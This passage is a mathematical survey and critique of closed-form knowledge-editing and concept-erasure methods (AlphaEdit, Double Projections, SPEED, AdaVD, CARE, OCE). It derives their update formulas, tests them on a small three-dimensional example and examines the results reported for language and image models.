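AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty on changes to these facts with a projection. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ are directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the sampled inputs along its direction. Let $\hat U$ contain the directions with eigenvalue zero, and let $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$. Then $PK_0=0$, so a weight change of the form $\Delta P$ gives zero on every sampled input. AlphaEdit minimises

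$$\lVert(W_0+\Delta P)k-v\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert_F^2.$$

With $r=v-W_0k$ for the intended change in the output, the solution for one fact is

$$\Delta P=\frac{r\,(Pk)^\top}{k\cdot Pk+1}.$$

The output for $k$ moves by $m/(m+1)$ of the intended change, where $m=k\cdot Pk$ is the squared length of the part of $k$ outside the protected span. The ridge term no longer disturbs the protected facts, but it weakens the edit when $m$ is small.

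After 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA 3, Fang and colleagues counted 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits as successful, against 65.7% of MEMIT's. The score for preserving other facts was 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT, down from 89.5 before editing. The constraint helped considerably, but some other facts still changed, even though the equation $\Delta PK_0=0$ seems to rule that out.

### Deriving Double Projections

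Zhang and colleagues apply the constraint to image models in a method called Double Projections. They also let the formula choose the vector to which the target is redirected, which they call the proxy, $c^*$. The editor supplies a safe subspace $\mathcal S$, the span of some harmless embeddings, and the full problem is

$$\min_{\Delta W,\;c^*\in\mathcal S}\;\lVert(W_0+\Delta W)c-W_0c^*\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta W C\rVert_F^2.$$

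Solving for both unknowns together normally takes many alternating steps. Zhang and colleagues take one step for each unknown, which gives an approximate closed-form solution.

They begin with the proxy, taking the point of the safe subspace nearest to the target. If the safe embeddings are the columns of a matrix $S$, every point of the subspace is $Sy$ for some $y$. Setting the derivative of $\lVert c-Sy\rVert^2$ to zero gives $S^\top S\,y=S^\top c$, and so

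$$c^*=S\,(S^\top S)^+S^\top c,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works when the safe embeddings are linearly dependent.

With a single safe embedding $a$, this formula gives

$$c^*=\frac{a\cdot c}{a\cdot a}\,a,$$

which is the anchor multiplied by a number. In the running example, with $c=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $a=(0,0,1)$, that number is zero, so the edit would send the target to the zero vector and not to the anchor. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a one-vector safe subspace reduce to UCE's choice, the anchor itself. Their main experiments use one anchor per target, so the projection onto the safe subspace plays no part in them.

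A separate test erased "church" from FLUX. A classifier still recognised a church in 12% of the images when "factory" was the only anchor, and in 3% when "tower" and "factory" spanned the safe subspace. The test covered only one concept, and the two versions differ in more than the number of vectors. With two vectors, the formula shortens the proxy to the target's projection onto the subspace, whereas a single anchor keeps its full length.

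The second step finds the weight change. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the vectors at right angles to all the preserved embeddings. The condition $\Delta WC=0$ means that every row of $\Delta W$ is such a vector, which is the same as writing $\Delta W=ZU^\top$ for some matrix $Z$. Now put

$$x=U^\top c,\qquad b=W_0(c^*-c).$$

The erasure error becomes $\lVert Zx-b\rVert^2$. If $x\ne0$, the matrix

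$$Z=\frac{b\,x^\top}{x\cdot x}$$

makes this error zero. No smaller matrix does, because $Zx=b$ requires $Z$ to have a norm of at least $\lVert b\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$, and this one has exactly that norm. The update is therefore

$$\Delta W=\frac{b\,x^\top U^\top}{x\cdot x}=\frac{b\,c_\perp^\top}{c_\perp\cdot c_\perp}.$$

The last form uses $Ux=UU^\top c=c_\perp$, where $c_\perp$ is the part of the target orthogonal to the preserved span. The preservation theorem holds because any vector in that span is $Cy$ for some $y$, and $\Delta WCy=0$, so the edited matrix gives it the same output as before. This covers the listed embeddings and all their linear combinations.

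### The same update as least squares without a ridge

When the target lies outside the preserved span, the final formula is also the minimum-norm solution of UCE's objective without a ridge, because both give the smallest $\Delta W$ with $\Delta WC=0$ and $\Delta Wc=b$. The same holds for several targets if their parts outside the preserved span are linearly independent.

Double Projections with a single anchor thus differs from published UCE in two ways. It has no ridge, and it resolves a conflict differently when the target lies inside the preserved span. Zhang and colleagues treat their comparison with UCE as a test of the null-space constraint, but the algebra implies that when the target lies outside the span, the comparison tests the effect of removing the ridge.

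AlphaEdit keeps both the constraint and a ridge penalty. Its formula is the limit of weighted least squares as the weight on preservation goes to infinity. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) makes the related argument that, in language models, null-space projection and MEMIT's inverse covariance matrix are two forms of the same constraint.

In the running example, with $W_0=I$, the anchor as the proxy and $p=(1,0,0)$ as the only preserved concept, the intended change is $b=a-c=(-0.8,\,-0.6,\,1)$, which has length 1.41. Since $c_\perp=(0,\,0.6,\,0)$, the edited matrix is

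$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.33&0\\0&0&0\\0&1.67&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It maps $p$ to itself and $c$ to $a$, as intended. The table compares it with the smallest edit that redirects the target without protecting anything, $\Delta W=b\,c^\top$.

| Distance moved by the output | Nothing preserved | $p$ held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Target $c$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Preserved $p$ | 1.13 | 0 |
| Unlisted $q=(0,1,0)$ | 0.85 | 2.36 |
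| Unlisted $s=(0.6,-0.8,0)$ | 0 | 1.89 |
| Norm of the weight change | 1.41 | 2.36 |

Holding $p$ fixed multiplies the norm of the weight change by $1/\lVert c_\perp\rVert=1.67$, the same factor as for an oblique projection. The unlisted $q$ now moves farther than the target. The concept $s$, which is orthogonal to the target and did not move before, moves by 1.89 in the direction away from the anchor. If the cosine between $c$ and $p$ were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the norm of the weight change would be about 10.

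*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies a different drawback, a weaker edit. According to the paper, AlphaEdit computes MEMIT's update first and then projects it, which shrinks the effect on any target that overlaps with the protected directions. In the example, projecting the unprotected update $b\,c^\top$ would leave only 36% of the intended movement. Solving the problem inside the null space restores the other 64% by making the weights larger, but with AlphaEdit's ridge of 1, the target would move by only $0.36/1.36$, or 26%, of the intended amount. An editor can therefore accept either a weaker erasure or a larger disturbance of unlisted concepts.

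The norm of the weight change is proportional to the length of $b$, so the choice of proxy can reduce it. Zhang and colleagues note that a richer safe subspace generally gives a smaller weight change. If the proxy in the example is the zero vector, which is the literal projection onto the anchor, the norm falls from 2.36 to 1.67 and the edited matrix is the oblique projection $Q$. If the safe subspace contains both $a$ and $p$, the proxy is $0.8\,p$ and the norm falls to 1. The edited matrix is then $R$, which deletes only the unshared part of the target. The smallest of these edits therefore leaves the target pointing in the same direction as its preserved neighbour.

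### Concepts outside the list

For any embedding $x$, the output moves by

$$\frac{c_\perp\cdot x}{c_\perp\cdot c_\perp}\;b.$$

Only the part of $x$ outside the preserved span affects how far the edit moves $x$. Adding a concept to the preserved list can protect unlisted concepts that resemble it, but it also shortens $c_\perp$, which magnifies any remaining movement.

To roughly estimate the size of the second effect, suppose that the target, an unlisted concept and $k$ preserved concepts are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. The unlisted concept's component along the direction of $c_\perp$ is typically $1/\sqrt d$, and the length of $c_\perp$ is about $\sqrt{1-k/d}$. The ratio of the two gives the unlisted concept's movement as a fraction of the target's, which is about $1/\sqrt{d-k}$. In 768 dimensions this is 4% with no preserved concepts, 8% with 600 and 35% with 760. Real concepts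 are not random vectors, and in the experiment by Gandikota and colleagues a long list of painters protected unlisted painters too. The calculation applies better to concepts unrelated to the list.

Zhang and colleagues erased "cassette player" from FLUX and tested seven other classes, including elephants, airliners and volleyballs. Classification accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points with Double Projections and 4.4 with UCE. Volleyballs had the largest fall, 4 points with Double Projections and 13 with UCE. They present this as a test of generalisation beyond the preserved list, but they also describe one of the seven, "loudspeaker", as part of the preservation matrix, so it is unclear how many of the classes were unlisted. The results still suggest that the large displacements in the three-dimensional example are not typical when the list is short and the space has many dimensions.

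A concept on the list can move too, because its embedding depends on the prompt. If $p$ has the embedding $(1,\,0.1,\,0)$ in some prompt, its output moves by 0.24, which is 17% of the target's movement. Without the constraint, it would have moved by 1.22. Zhang and colleagues cite this dependence to explain why accuracy on other classes still fell by 2.4 points on average in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They attribute the dependence mainly to position, writing the input to the edited matrix as a word's embedding plus a vector for its place in the prompt. But that sum is the input to the text encoder, and the key and value matrices receive the encoder's output. Their other explanation, that self-attention in the encoder mixes the tokens, therefore seems more accurate.

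In FLUX, they edit the embedding layer, which they say acts before either effect. A prompt made only of preserved tokens should then produce exactly the same image as before the edit. They still measured differences between the images of non-target concepts before and after the edit, perhaps because the prompts contained words that were not preserved.

### When the preserved concepts fill the space

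The derivation requires $x\neq0$, so the target must have a part outside the preserved span. If the editor preserves both $p$ and $q$ in the example, the target is a combination of the two and $x=0$. The pseudoinverse then gives $Z=0$, and the model still draws the target as before. UCE would instead have balanced erasing the target against preserving $p$ and $q$. If the preserved embeddings span the whole space, $U$ has no columns and no target can be edited.

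An exact edit can disturb other concepts even before that point. If the editor preserves $p$ and $r=(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)$, the part of the target outside their span has length 0.36, so an exact edit exists, but its norm is 3.9. This edit moves the output for the anchor $a$ by 3.1, whereas the first version left it unchanged. The target still gets the intended output, because the formula uses the output that the original weights gave the anchor. But a prompt for the anchor, such as "sphere", would no longer produce that output. Adding the anchor to the preserved list does not help in three dimensions, because $p$, $r$ and $a$ span the whole space.

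### Protecting only the strongest directions

Long lists usually contain near-duplicates, so most of their content lies in fewer directions than their rank. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a truncated version of the edit. A singular value decomposition of $C$ gives directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how much the preserved embeddings extend along each direction. The truncated edit protects only the first $k$ directions and may use all the others. The derivation is the same, except that $U$ now contains every direction at right angles to the first $k$.

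For a listed embedding $p_i$, the theorem on preservation guarantees

$$\lVert\Delta W p_i\rVert\le\lVert Z\rVert\,\sigma_{k+1}.$$

The proof splits $p_i$ into its component along the protected directions, on which $\Delta W$ is zero, and the remainder. Each listed embedding is a column of $C$, so the length of its remainder is at most the largest discarded singular value, $\sigma_{k+1}$. Multiplying by $Z$ scales that length by at most $\lVert Z\rVert$.

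For example, suppose the list of preserved embeddings contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,\,0.1,\,0)$, which could be the same word in two prompts. Together they span the plane that contains the target, so holding both exactly fixed also fixes the target, and no edit is possible. Their singular values are 1.42 and 0.07. If the edit protects only the stronger direction, the target reaches the anchor and each preserved embedding moves by 0.13, compared with the theorem's limit of 0.18.

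The bound does not limit $\lVert Z\rVert$. For one target, $\lVert Z\rVert$ equals $\lVert b\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$, which is large when most of the target lies along the protected directions. Protecting fewer directions lowers $\lVert Z\rVert$ but raises $\sigma_{k+1}$. The bound also doesn't apply to unlisted concepts, which can lie entirely along the discarded directions.

The theorem on erasure concerns several targets at once. Put their parts outside the protected directions into a matrix $X$, one column per target, and the intended changes into a matrix $B$. The edit changes the outputs for the targets by $B\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the row space of $X$. If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, $\Pi$ is the identity and every target reaches its proxy. Otherwise the changes mix. For two targets with the same part outside the protected directions,

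$$\Pi=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and both move by the average $\tfrac12(b_1+b_2)$.

Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a minimum distance that each target must move. They assume that $B$ sends no nonzero vector in the row space of $X$ to zero, which for two targets means that $b_1+b_2\neq0$. But the bound does not limit how far a target ends up from its proxy. In the example with the average, both targets move by at least the guaranteed amount but may still end up far from where the editor wanted them. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ nearly cancel, the guaranteed amount is close to zero.

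Truncation is standard practice. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ usually has full rank in language models, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. The eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ are the squares of the singular values of $K_0$, so a sampled input can have a component of length up to 0.1 along directions the edit can use.

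These small leaks add up over successive edits. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA 3 in sequence and measured the total change in the outputs for protected inputs. The change kept growing under AlphaEdit and often exceeded the change under MEMIT, which uses only a penalty. Their remedy restores the penalty inside the approximate null space, adds past edits to the protected inputs, and periodically recomputes the projection. They report that their method still worked after 10,000 edits, when most other methods had ruined the model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes a related limit, that AlphaEdit computes its null space only once, from a fixed sample of what the model knows. A closed-form edit takes only seconds, so the operator of an image model can avoid the build-up by recomputing one joint edit from the original weights whenever a new target arrives.

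### How SPEED chooses what to preserve

Li and colleagues ran into the same problem with image models. Their lists of concepts to preserve contained 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artistic styles, but the embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have only 768 dimensions. A list long enough to cover what users care about leaves no exact null space. Their method, SPEED, tries to shorten the list and choose its concepts better.

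To prove their claim that UCE's preservation error cannot reach zero, they assume a nonzero ridge, a full-rank weight matrix, preserved embeddings that do not span the space, and an erasure that requires some change. These assumptions are not quite sufficient. If the target is at right angles to every preserved concept, UCE leaves those concepts unchanged whatever the ridge. The proof fails in this case because it bounds the length of a matrix product using the smallest nonzero singular value, and that bound does not hold when the product is zero.

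For a single target, the correct condition is easy to derive from the equation $Nw=c$. If no preserved concept moves, then $w\cdot p=0$ for each of them, and the equation reduces to

$$(c\cdot w)\,c+\lambda w=c.$$

This makes $w$ a multiple of $c$, so the target must be at right angles to every preserved concept. With a ridge and any overlap between the target and the preserved concepts, UCE disturbs at least one preserved concept, and Li and colleagues are right about the cases that matter in practice.

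SPEED first shortens its list of concepts to preserve. It computes how far an edit with no preserved concepts would move each listed concept, and drops every concept whose squared distance is below the average. With one target, this keeps the concepts most closely related to the target. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar list, citing earlier work which found that erasing a concept mainly affects its near neighbours.

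The filter can miss concepts that the final edit damages, because it measures damage from an unprotected edit, while SPEED applies a constrained one. In the running example, $s$ is at right angles to the target, so the unprotected edit does not move it and the filter discards it. But the constrained edit, which holds $p$ fixed, moves $s$ by 1.89. Repeating the filter with the constrained edit would catch such concepts but make the list longer.

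SPEED then adds variants of the concepts that remain. It adds noise only along the directions that the weight matrix shrinks most, so each variant produces nearly the same output as the original concept. Random noise would produce meaningless embeddings and use up directions. By default, SPEED makes ten variants of each concept along a single direction $u$, then filters them too.

In exact algebra, the thousands of extra embeddings add at most one constraint. If $\Delta W$ is zero on a concept and on one variant of it, it is also zero on $u$, and therefore on all the other variants. The extra embeddings may have a larger effect through truncation. SPEED ignores directions with eigenvalues below 0.1, or 0.0001 when it erases many concepts. Repeating a concept ten times increases its contribution to the eigenvalues, which lifts more of its weaker components above the threshold. Li and colleagues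 attribute the benefit to wider coverage of related concepts, but their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The last component holds two embeddings fixed in every edit. One is the start marker, whose embedding is the same in every prompt because no tokens come before it. The other is the empty prompt. With both embeddings in $C_2$, SPEED minimises the erasure error plus a ridge term, subject to $\Delta P\,C_2=0$. Lagrange multipliers give a closed-form solution. If the null space were exact, adding the two embeddings to the list of preserved concepts would have the same effect. When the null space is truncated, the listed concepts are only approximately fixed, but the separate constraint keeps these two embeddings exactly fixed.

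For nudity, the preserved list contains only the empty prompt. The constraint then duplicates what the projection guarantees, and the formula requires inverting a singular matrix. Li and colleagues add half the identity matrix to make it invertible, so the constraint on the start marker no longer holds exactly.

They tested the components by erasing Van Gogh's style. In the table, similarity to the target is the CLIP score between the images and prompts for Van Gogh. Change in other styles is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the images changed as a group, averaged over four other painters. Lower is better for both. The values for UCE and the last row are averages of the figures that Li and colleagues give for each painter.

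| Edit | Similarity to target | Change in other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75 | – |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.5 |
| Null-space constraint with the whole list | 27.20 | 50.4 |
| The same, with start marker and empty prompt fixed | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| The same, with filtering | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| Full SPEED, with variants added | 26.29 | 29.4 |
| Full SPEED, editing keys as well as values | 26.24 | 42.0 |

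With the whole list, the null-space constraint preserved other painters no better than UCE, but it also erased more of Van Gogh, so the comparison somewhat understates its performance. Filtering the list improved both erasure and preservation, as one would expect if the long list had been blocking the erasure and forcing the truncation to discard directions that mattered. SPEED edits only the value matrices, which accounts for much of its lead. When Li and colleagues also edited the keys, as UCE does, the change in other styles rose to nearly UCE's level, although the erasure remained stronger.

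## What changes when the edit acts on a layer's output?

UCE, Double Projections and SPEED compute a weight change from the embeddings that enter a layer. For one target, the new matrix is $W_0+b\,w^\top$, and the inner product $w\cdot x$ sets how far the output for an embedding $x$ moves. An edit can instead keep $W_0$ and multiply its output by a matrix $T$, so that the layer returns $TW_0x$. This kind of edit depends on the overlap between concepts' outputs $W_0x$ rather than between their embeddings $x$.

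Write $v_t=W_0c$ for the target's output. Projecting it out gives

$$TW_0=W_0-\frac{v_t\,(W_0^\top v_t)^\top}{v_t\cdot v_t},$$

which is again a rank-one change, with $w$ proportional to $W_0^\top W_0c$. This vector depends on the layer's weights, whereas UCE uses the same $w$ in every layer. Take the running example, with $c=(0.8,0.6,0)$, $p=(1,0,0)$ and $a=(0,0,1)$. In a layer that doubles the second coordinate, the cosine between the outputs for $c$ and $p$ falls from 0.8 to 0.55, and projecting out the target leaves $p$ with 83% of its length. In a layer that halves the second coordinate, the cosine rises to 0.94 and $p$ keeps only 35%.

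If a layer gives two concepts the same output, no $T$ applied to that output can separate them, but an edit based on embeddings still can.

### AdaVD: subtracting the target from each token

AdaVD, the method of Wang and colleagues, subtracts from each token's value $v$ its component along a target value $v_t$. To obtain $v_t$, the software encodes the target phrase, keeps the embedding of its last word, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh", and passes it through each layer's value matrix. The full version multiplies the correction by a factor $\delta$:

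$$v-\delta\,\frac{v_t\cdot v}{v_t\cdot v_t}\,v_t.$$

With $\delta=1$ this is the orthogonal projection, which damages $p$ in the example because $c$ and $p$ share the first coordinate. For two cartoon characters, such a coordinate might represent bold outlines and flat colours. The inner product $v_t\cdot v$ adds up the agreement over all coordinates, including both those common to cartoons and those specific to Snoopy. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* gives brushwork as the shared feature for painters and the general structure of a face for celebrities.

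Wang and colleagues limit this damage by letting $\delta$ depend on the cosine between the two values:

$$\delta=\frac{s}{1+e^{-k(\cos(v_t,v)-\epsilon)}}.$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ marks where strong erasure begins, $k$ sets how sharply it begins, and $s$ is the maximum strength. The settings for objects, styles and celebrities are $\epsilon=0.93$, $k=100$ and $s=2$. The table shows the effect of these settings on a single token.

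| Cosine with the target | Factor $\delta$ | Turn with $\delta$ fixed at 1 | Turn with AdaVD's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.00 | 41° | 0° |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 53° | 0° |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 64° | 2° |
| 0.93 | 1.00 | 68° | 68° |
| 0.95 | 1.76 | 72° | 138° |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | none: the value becomes zero | 180° |

The factor works almost like a switch. It leaves $p$ alone in the example, and it would also protect Mickey Mouse when the target is Snoopy, because the cosine Wang and colleagues report between the two, 0.65, is below the threshold. The factor damages a near-duplicate above the threshold more than the plain projection would.

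The last row is surprising because Wang and colleagues describe AdaVD as a projection onto the vectors at right angles to the target, which would make the target's value zero. With $s=2$, AdaVD instead changes that value to $-0.998\,v_t$, reversing it and keeping nearly all its length. This may help erasure, because a cross-attention layer returns a weighted average of the values. The tokens after "Snoopy", including the end markers, also carry traces of Snoopy, and a reversed value can cancel them where a zero could not. When Wang and colleagues set the values of either the words or the end markers to zero, they found that the end markers carry some content, though less than the words.

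Lowering the threshold to 0.6 visibly changed pictures of Mickey Mouse. At that threshold, with $s=2$, the factor for a cosine of 0.65 is 1.99, which turns the value by 81 degrees, twice as far as the plain projection. The factor thus determines which tokens change, but it does not separate Snoopy from cartoons in general within $v_t$.

Wang and colleagues also visualised the component that AdaVD subtracts. The images resembled the target for target prompts and showed no recognisable pattern for other prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the method isolates the target. But AdaVD subtracts almost nothing below the threshold, so the images for other prompts would have been empty even if $v_t$ contained much that other concepts share.

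AdaVD can fail when several words in a prompt evoke the target. It did not remove Van Gogh's style from a prompt that also mentioned *The Starry Night*. Wang and colleagues fixed this by doubling $s$ or by adding "Starry Night" as another target. Doubling $s$ hardly affects a token well below the threshold, because the edit to that token stays close to zero, but it changes the value for "Gogh" from about $-v_t$ to about $-3v_t$. The fix therefore probably works by letting one word outweigh the others.

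With several targets $v_1,\dots,v_n$, AdaVD writes the projection of $v$ onto their span as a sum $\sum_h\beta_hv_h$ and multiplies each term by its own factor $\delta_h$. Wang and colleagues assume the targets differ in meaning. If two targets nearly coincide, the coefficients $\beta_h$ can be large with opposite signs, and unequal factors stop the terms from cancelling. For example, suppose two target values have a cosine of 0.99, and a token's value lies in their plane and has cosines of 0.95 and 0.896 with them. The coefficients are then 3.1 and −2.2, the factors are 1.76 and 0.07, and the edited value is 4.4 times as long as the original. Listing synonyms of the target as a precaution could therefore distort some tokens badly.

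### Taking the neighbours' part out of the direction first

A threshold cannot separate a neighbour from the target's own variants when they are equally close to the target. In PARSE, Saha and colleagues instead change the direction, erasing only along the part of $v_t$ outside the span of the retained values.

In the example that direction is $(0,1,0)$. Removing the component along it leaves $p$ unchanged, but the target becomes $(0.8,0,0)$, which still has four fifths of its original length. A factor of 2 works better and also leaves $p$ unchanged. It moves the target to $(0.8,-0.6,0)$, which is 74 degrees from where it started instead of 37. No factor changes the 0.8, because the direction has no component along the first axis.

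CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, softens this rule. Let $b_1,\dots,b_M$ be the values of $M$ retained concepts. A good direction $d$ has small inner products with them and a fixed inner product with the target, which suggests minimising

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}(b_m\cdot d)^2+\gamma\,\lVert d\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad v_t\cdot d=1.$$

Put $\Sigma_R=\frac1M\sum_m b_mb_m^\top+\gamma I$, so that the objective is $d^\top\Sigma_R\,d$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes $\Sigma_R\,d$ a multiple of $v_t$, and therefore

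$$d\;\propto\;\Sigma_R^{-1}v_t.$$

The length of $d$ does not matter, because it cancels in the update

$$v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d.$$

CARE keeps AdaVD's formula for $\delta$, still computed from the cosine between $v$ and the original $v_t$.

The paper calls $\Sigma_R$ a covariance matrix, but it does not subtract the mean of the retained values. Keeping the mean is useful when the retained concepts share a component. If every retained celebrity has the same general face component, a true covariance would be zero along that component, whereas $\Sigma_R$ is large along it, so CARE protects it.

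Inverting $\Sigma_R$ directly would be slow for long value vectors. The Woodbury identity reduces the work to a matrix with one row per retained concept, six by default. With the retained values as the rows of $B$,

$$\gamma\,d=v_t-B^\top\big(BB^\top+M\gamma I\big)^{-1}B\,v_t.$$

The subtracted term is the ridge-regression estimate of the target from the retained concepts, so CARE erases along the part of the target that this regression does not predict. As the shrinkage parameter $\gamma$ approaches zero, the regression becomes ordinary least squares, and the erased direction becomes the part of the target outside the span of the retained concepts. As $\gamma$ grows, the estimate shrinks to zero, and the erased direction approaches $v_t$. Between these extremes, the weight on a retained direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ in $\frac1M B^\top B$ is reduced to $\gamma/(\lambda+\gamma)$, relative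 to a direction orthogonal to every retained concept.

For the running example, with $p$ as the only retained concept and $\delta=1$, the results are:

| Shrinkage $\gamma$ | Length left to the target | Distance moved by $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Approaching infinity | 0 | 0.80 |

Small values favour preservation and large values favour erasure. The middle column also gives the distance that the unlisted concept $s=(0.6,-0.8,0)$, which is at right angles to the target, moves. In this example, strongly protecting $p$ therefore harms both $s$ and the erasure.

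Erasure can increase abruptly with $\gamma$. For both Bruce Lee and Melania Trump, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* found almost no erasure at $\gamma=0.1$ and strong erasure at 0.2. The direction $d$ changes smoothly over that range, so the jump probably arises in the nonlinear steps that follow. Lowering $\gamma$ slightly may therefore reduce erasure a lot.

The paper also shows that the update changes $v$ as little as possible. Among all vectors $z$ with $d\cdot z=(1-\delta)\,d\cdot v$, the edited value is the closest to $v$. These vectors form a plane whose nearest point to $v$ has the form $v-\alpha d$, and substituting this into the condition gives $\alpha=\delta\,(d\cdot v)/(d\cdot d)$. The paper states the result for $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The same algebra covers AdaVD's factor of 2, but the component along $d$ is then reversed instead of reduced. The result takes $d$ as given,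 so it provides no reason to prefer CARE's direction to another.

UCE uses nearly the same direction as CARE. Its vector $w=N^{-1}c$ is a multiple of $\big(\sum_jc_jc_j^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}c$, where the sum runs over the preserved concepts, because the target's own term in $N$ only rescales the result. This is CARE's formula with embeddings in place of values and $\lambda=M\gamma$. Both methods measure the overlap with their vector, $w$ for UCE and $d$ for CARE, but UCE then moves the output towards the anchor, while CARE moves it along $d$.

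CARE could instead have subtracted a multiple of $v_t$, giving

$$v-\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot v_t}\,v_t,$$

which sends the target to zero for every $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.2$ in the example, this map moves $p$ by 0.29 instead of 0.22 and $s$ by 0.86 instead of 0.65. As $\gamma$ approaches zero it becomes the oblique projection, with the same stretching. By moving along $d$, CARE avoids stretching and leaves part of the target behind.

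### Scaling and rotating a cat

Sun and colleagues argue that all such edits have the wrong form, because adding a term to the weights simultaneously changes the columns' lengths, their directions and the angles between them. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), instead multiplies the whole weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix $\Omega$, one with $\Omega^\top\Omega=I$. This rotates or reflects every output and preserves all lengths and angles.

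They based this choice on their cat experiment, in which halving the weights did little, applying the same small rotation to every column removed the cat, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. They concluded from the last result that image quality depends on the angles between columns.

The halving test halves the output for every token, so it does not show what happens when a projection makes a neighbouring concept's vector shorter than the rest. Halving moves each output by half its length, which is as far as a 29-degree rotation moves it. If the small rotation was below 29 degrees, it changed the picture more than halving did while moving the outputs less, which would be evidence that direction is important for this one concept.

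Rotating the columns separately changes the lengths of the outputs as well as angles, because each output is a sum of the columns weighted by the entries of the embedding. For example, two equal columns $(1,0)$ add up to $(2,0)$, but if one of them turns by 180 degrees, they add up to zero. The ruined image in this test therefore can't be attributed to angles alone.

The shared rotation counts against part of the argument for OCE. It preserved every angle between outputs, but the cat still disappeared. The later layers are frozen and respond to outputs in their original orientation, so an edit that preserves a concept has to keep that concept's own direction as well as its angles to other concepts.

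### The rotation that fits best

To find the rotation, OCE starts from UCE's objective and restricts the new matrix to the form $\Omega W_0$. Let the columns of $A$ be the original outputs for the targets and preserved concepts, and let the columns of $B$ be the desired outputs: the anchors' outputs for the targets, and the old outputs for the preserved concepts. The task is

$$\min_{\Omega^\top\Omega=I}\lVert\Omega A-B\rVert_F^2,$$

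which statisticians know as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert\Omega A-B\rVert_F^2=\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Omega^\top M),\qquad M=BA^\top.$$

Only the last term depends on $\Omega$, so the best $\Omega$ maximises the trace. Let $M=U\Sigma V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Omega^\top M)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,V^\top\Omega^\top U)=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(V^\top\Omega^\top U)_{ii}.$$

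The matrix $V^\top\Omega^\top U$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when this matrix is the identity, which means

$$\Omega=UV^\top.$$

The paper's main text has $\mathrm{tr}(\Omega M)$ instead, whose maximum is at the transpose $VU^\top$. The version in the appendix matches the stated solution.

To preserve other concepts, Sun and colleagues combine neighbours of the target with a general term, the average of $xx^\top$ over all token embeddings $x$ in a set of 30,000 image captions. They compute this term once and reuse it, because it does not depend on the target.

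### What a rotation cannot do

No orthogonal matrix can produce the desired outputs in the running example. An orthogonal matrix $\Omega$ preserves inner products, so $(\Omega c)\cdot(\Omega p)=c\cdot p=0.8$, but sending $c$ to $a$ and leaving $p$ fixed would require an inner product of $a\cdot p=0$. The angle between $c$ and $p$ is 37 degrees and the angle between $a$ and $p$ is 90 degrees, so the angular errors in $\Omega c$ and $\Omega p$ must add up to at least 53 degrees.

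With equal weights, the Procrustes solution splits the error evenly. It sends $c$ to $(0.45,\,0,\,0.89)$ and $p$ to $(0.89,\,0,\,0.45)$, each 27 degrees from its intended position. If $p$ must stay exactly fixed, the closest the target can get to the anchor is $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$, which again keeps the 0.8 that the target shares with $p$. More generally, a rotation that fixes the span of the preserved concepts also fixes the target's component in that span, so it can move only the rest.

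The table compares these rotations with the null-space edit, which adds a term to the weights and meets both requirements. The unlisted concept is $q=(0,1,0)$.

| Edit in the example | Target's distance from the anchor | $p$ moves by | $q$ moves by | Anchor moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space edit, $p$ fixed | 0 | 0 | 2.36 | 0 |
| Rotation, equal weights | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Rotation, $p$ fixed | 0.89 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
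| Rotation, anchor preserved too, equal weights | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

A rotation never lengthens an output, which limits the damage to $q$. However, when it moves the target to a new position, it must also move whatever was there. When $p$ is fixed, $q$ moves to the anchor's old output and the anchor moves onto the line of $q$. If the anchor were "sphere", prompts for spheres would no longer produce them. Preserving the anchor as well reduces this effect, but then the target turns by only 35 degrees.

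The edit can succeed exactly only if the anchor's output has the same length as the target's and the same inner product with each preserved output. This favours an anchor that resembles the target, and Sun and colleagues choose anchors from the same broad category, such as "dog" for "cat". However, the edit cannot send the target's output exactly to that of an anchor on the preserved list. $\Omega$ would have to leave the anchor's output fixed and send the target's output to the same place, which is possible only if the two outputs were already equal.

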